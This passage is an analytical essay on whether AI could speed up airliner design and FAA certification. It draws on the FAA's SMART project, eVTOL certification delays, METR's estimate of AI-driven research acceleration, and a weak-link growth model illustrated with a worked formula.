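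The FAA's main AI project, a platform called SMART, has a different purpose. It is meant to predict conflicts between aircraft in the air up to two hours ahead instead of 15 minutes. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes one participant as saying the project was not focused on "safety critical functions". *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by November the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, was saying the agency was also exploring AI for certifying new aviation technology.

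JDA thinks AI could soon sort a manufacturer's evidence, match it to the rules, and point out missing or outdated documents, but does not think AI should decide the safety requirements. That division seems sensible for now, because a sorting mistake wastes time but can be corrected by an engineer, whereas a mistake in a requirement could affect every aircraft of that type.

The US government is also trying to change how it approves new airliners. In June 2026 the FAA announced that it would begin rewriting its rules to shorten approval (AeroXplorer, 2026). In October the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster certification while the FAA was holding back the 737 MAX 10 over a software problem, according to *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren* on airliners.de. Faster approval can conflict with careful review when a regulator finds a fault late in the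 process.

Makers of electric air taxis, small aircraft that take off vertically, have had less old software and bureaucracy to replace than Boeing, but they have still faced delays. No such aircraft received an FAA type certificate in 2026, and companies again postponed their launches, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). But these aircraft also need new safety rules, so their delays do not show how much AI could help with a more conventional design.

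### Whether AI will remove the bottlenecks

AI seems to have sped up AI research more than simulation sped up airliner development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent evaluator with access to the AI company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that most of this speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

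Software researchers need computer chips, but they can run an experiment, read the result and try again, sometimes on the same day, without first building a wing or getting a type certificate. METR's finding shows that AI can speed up a whole process when most of the steps take place on computers, although METR measured progress on tasks with clear goals, which suit AI well. The finding gives little reason to expect the same speedup in a process that depends on factories and flight tests.

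Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Airliner development includes both kinds of task, since engineers can check software by running tests, but deciding whether an unusual design is safe enough requires judgment.

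Some economists have turned the idea of a bottleneck into a model. In a "weak link" model, each task is essential, and doing one very well cannot make up for doing another badly. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and concluded that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve may limit growth. With two equally important tasks, a simple version is

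output = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are productivity in the two tasks. If both are 1, output is 1. If AI raises a to 10 and b stays at 1, output rises to 1.82, and even an infinite a would raise it only to 2. This is Amdahl's law for a tool that affects half the schedule. But if AI also raises b to 10, output rises to 10. The model therefore supports pessimism about speedups only while some essential task cannot be automated.

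People who expect much faster growth think AI will eventually automate those tasks too. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu considered it plausible that AI able to replace most human labor could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. They were not confident that this would happen, partly because regulation and hard-to-automate tasks could prevent it. Their argument is about the whole economy, but part of it applies to a single factory. Once analysis and paperwork are quick, a company has more to gain from investing in faster tooling than in better software.

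Robots would have to do much of that work. They could set up machine tools, install wiring or prepare test aircraft overnight. But aircraft factories already use a lot of automation, and it can cause delays, as automatic wing drilling did on the A350. A robot that can reliably drill a familiar panel may still need months of adjustment before it can build a new wing design.

Faster robots also would not help with tests that measure the effect of time or repeated use, such as an engine's endurance tests. AI could reduce the number of redesigns that need new tests, or give regulators enough confidence to accept a shorter test. Manufacturers would first have to use physical tests to show that AI's predictions hold for new materials and designs.
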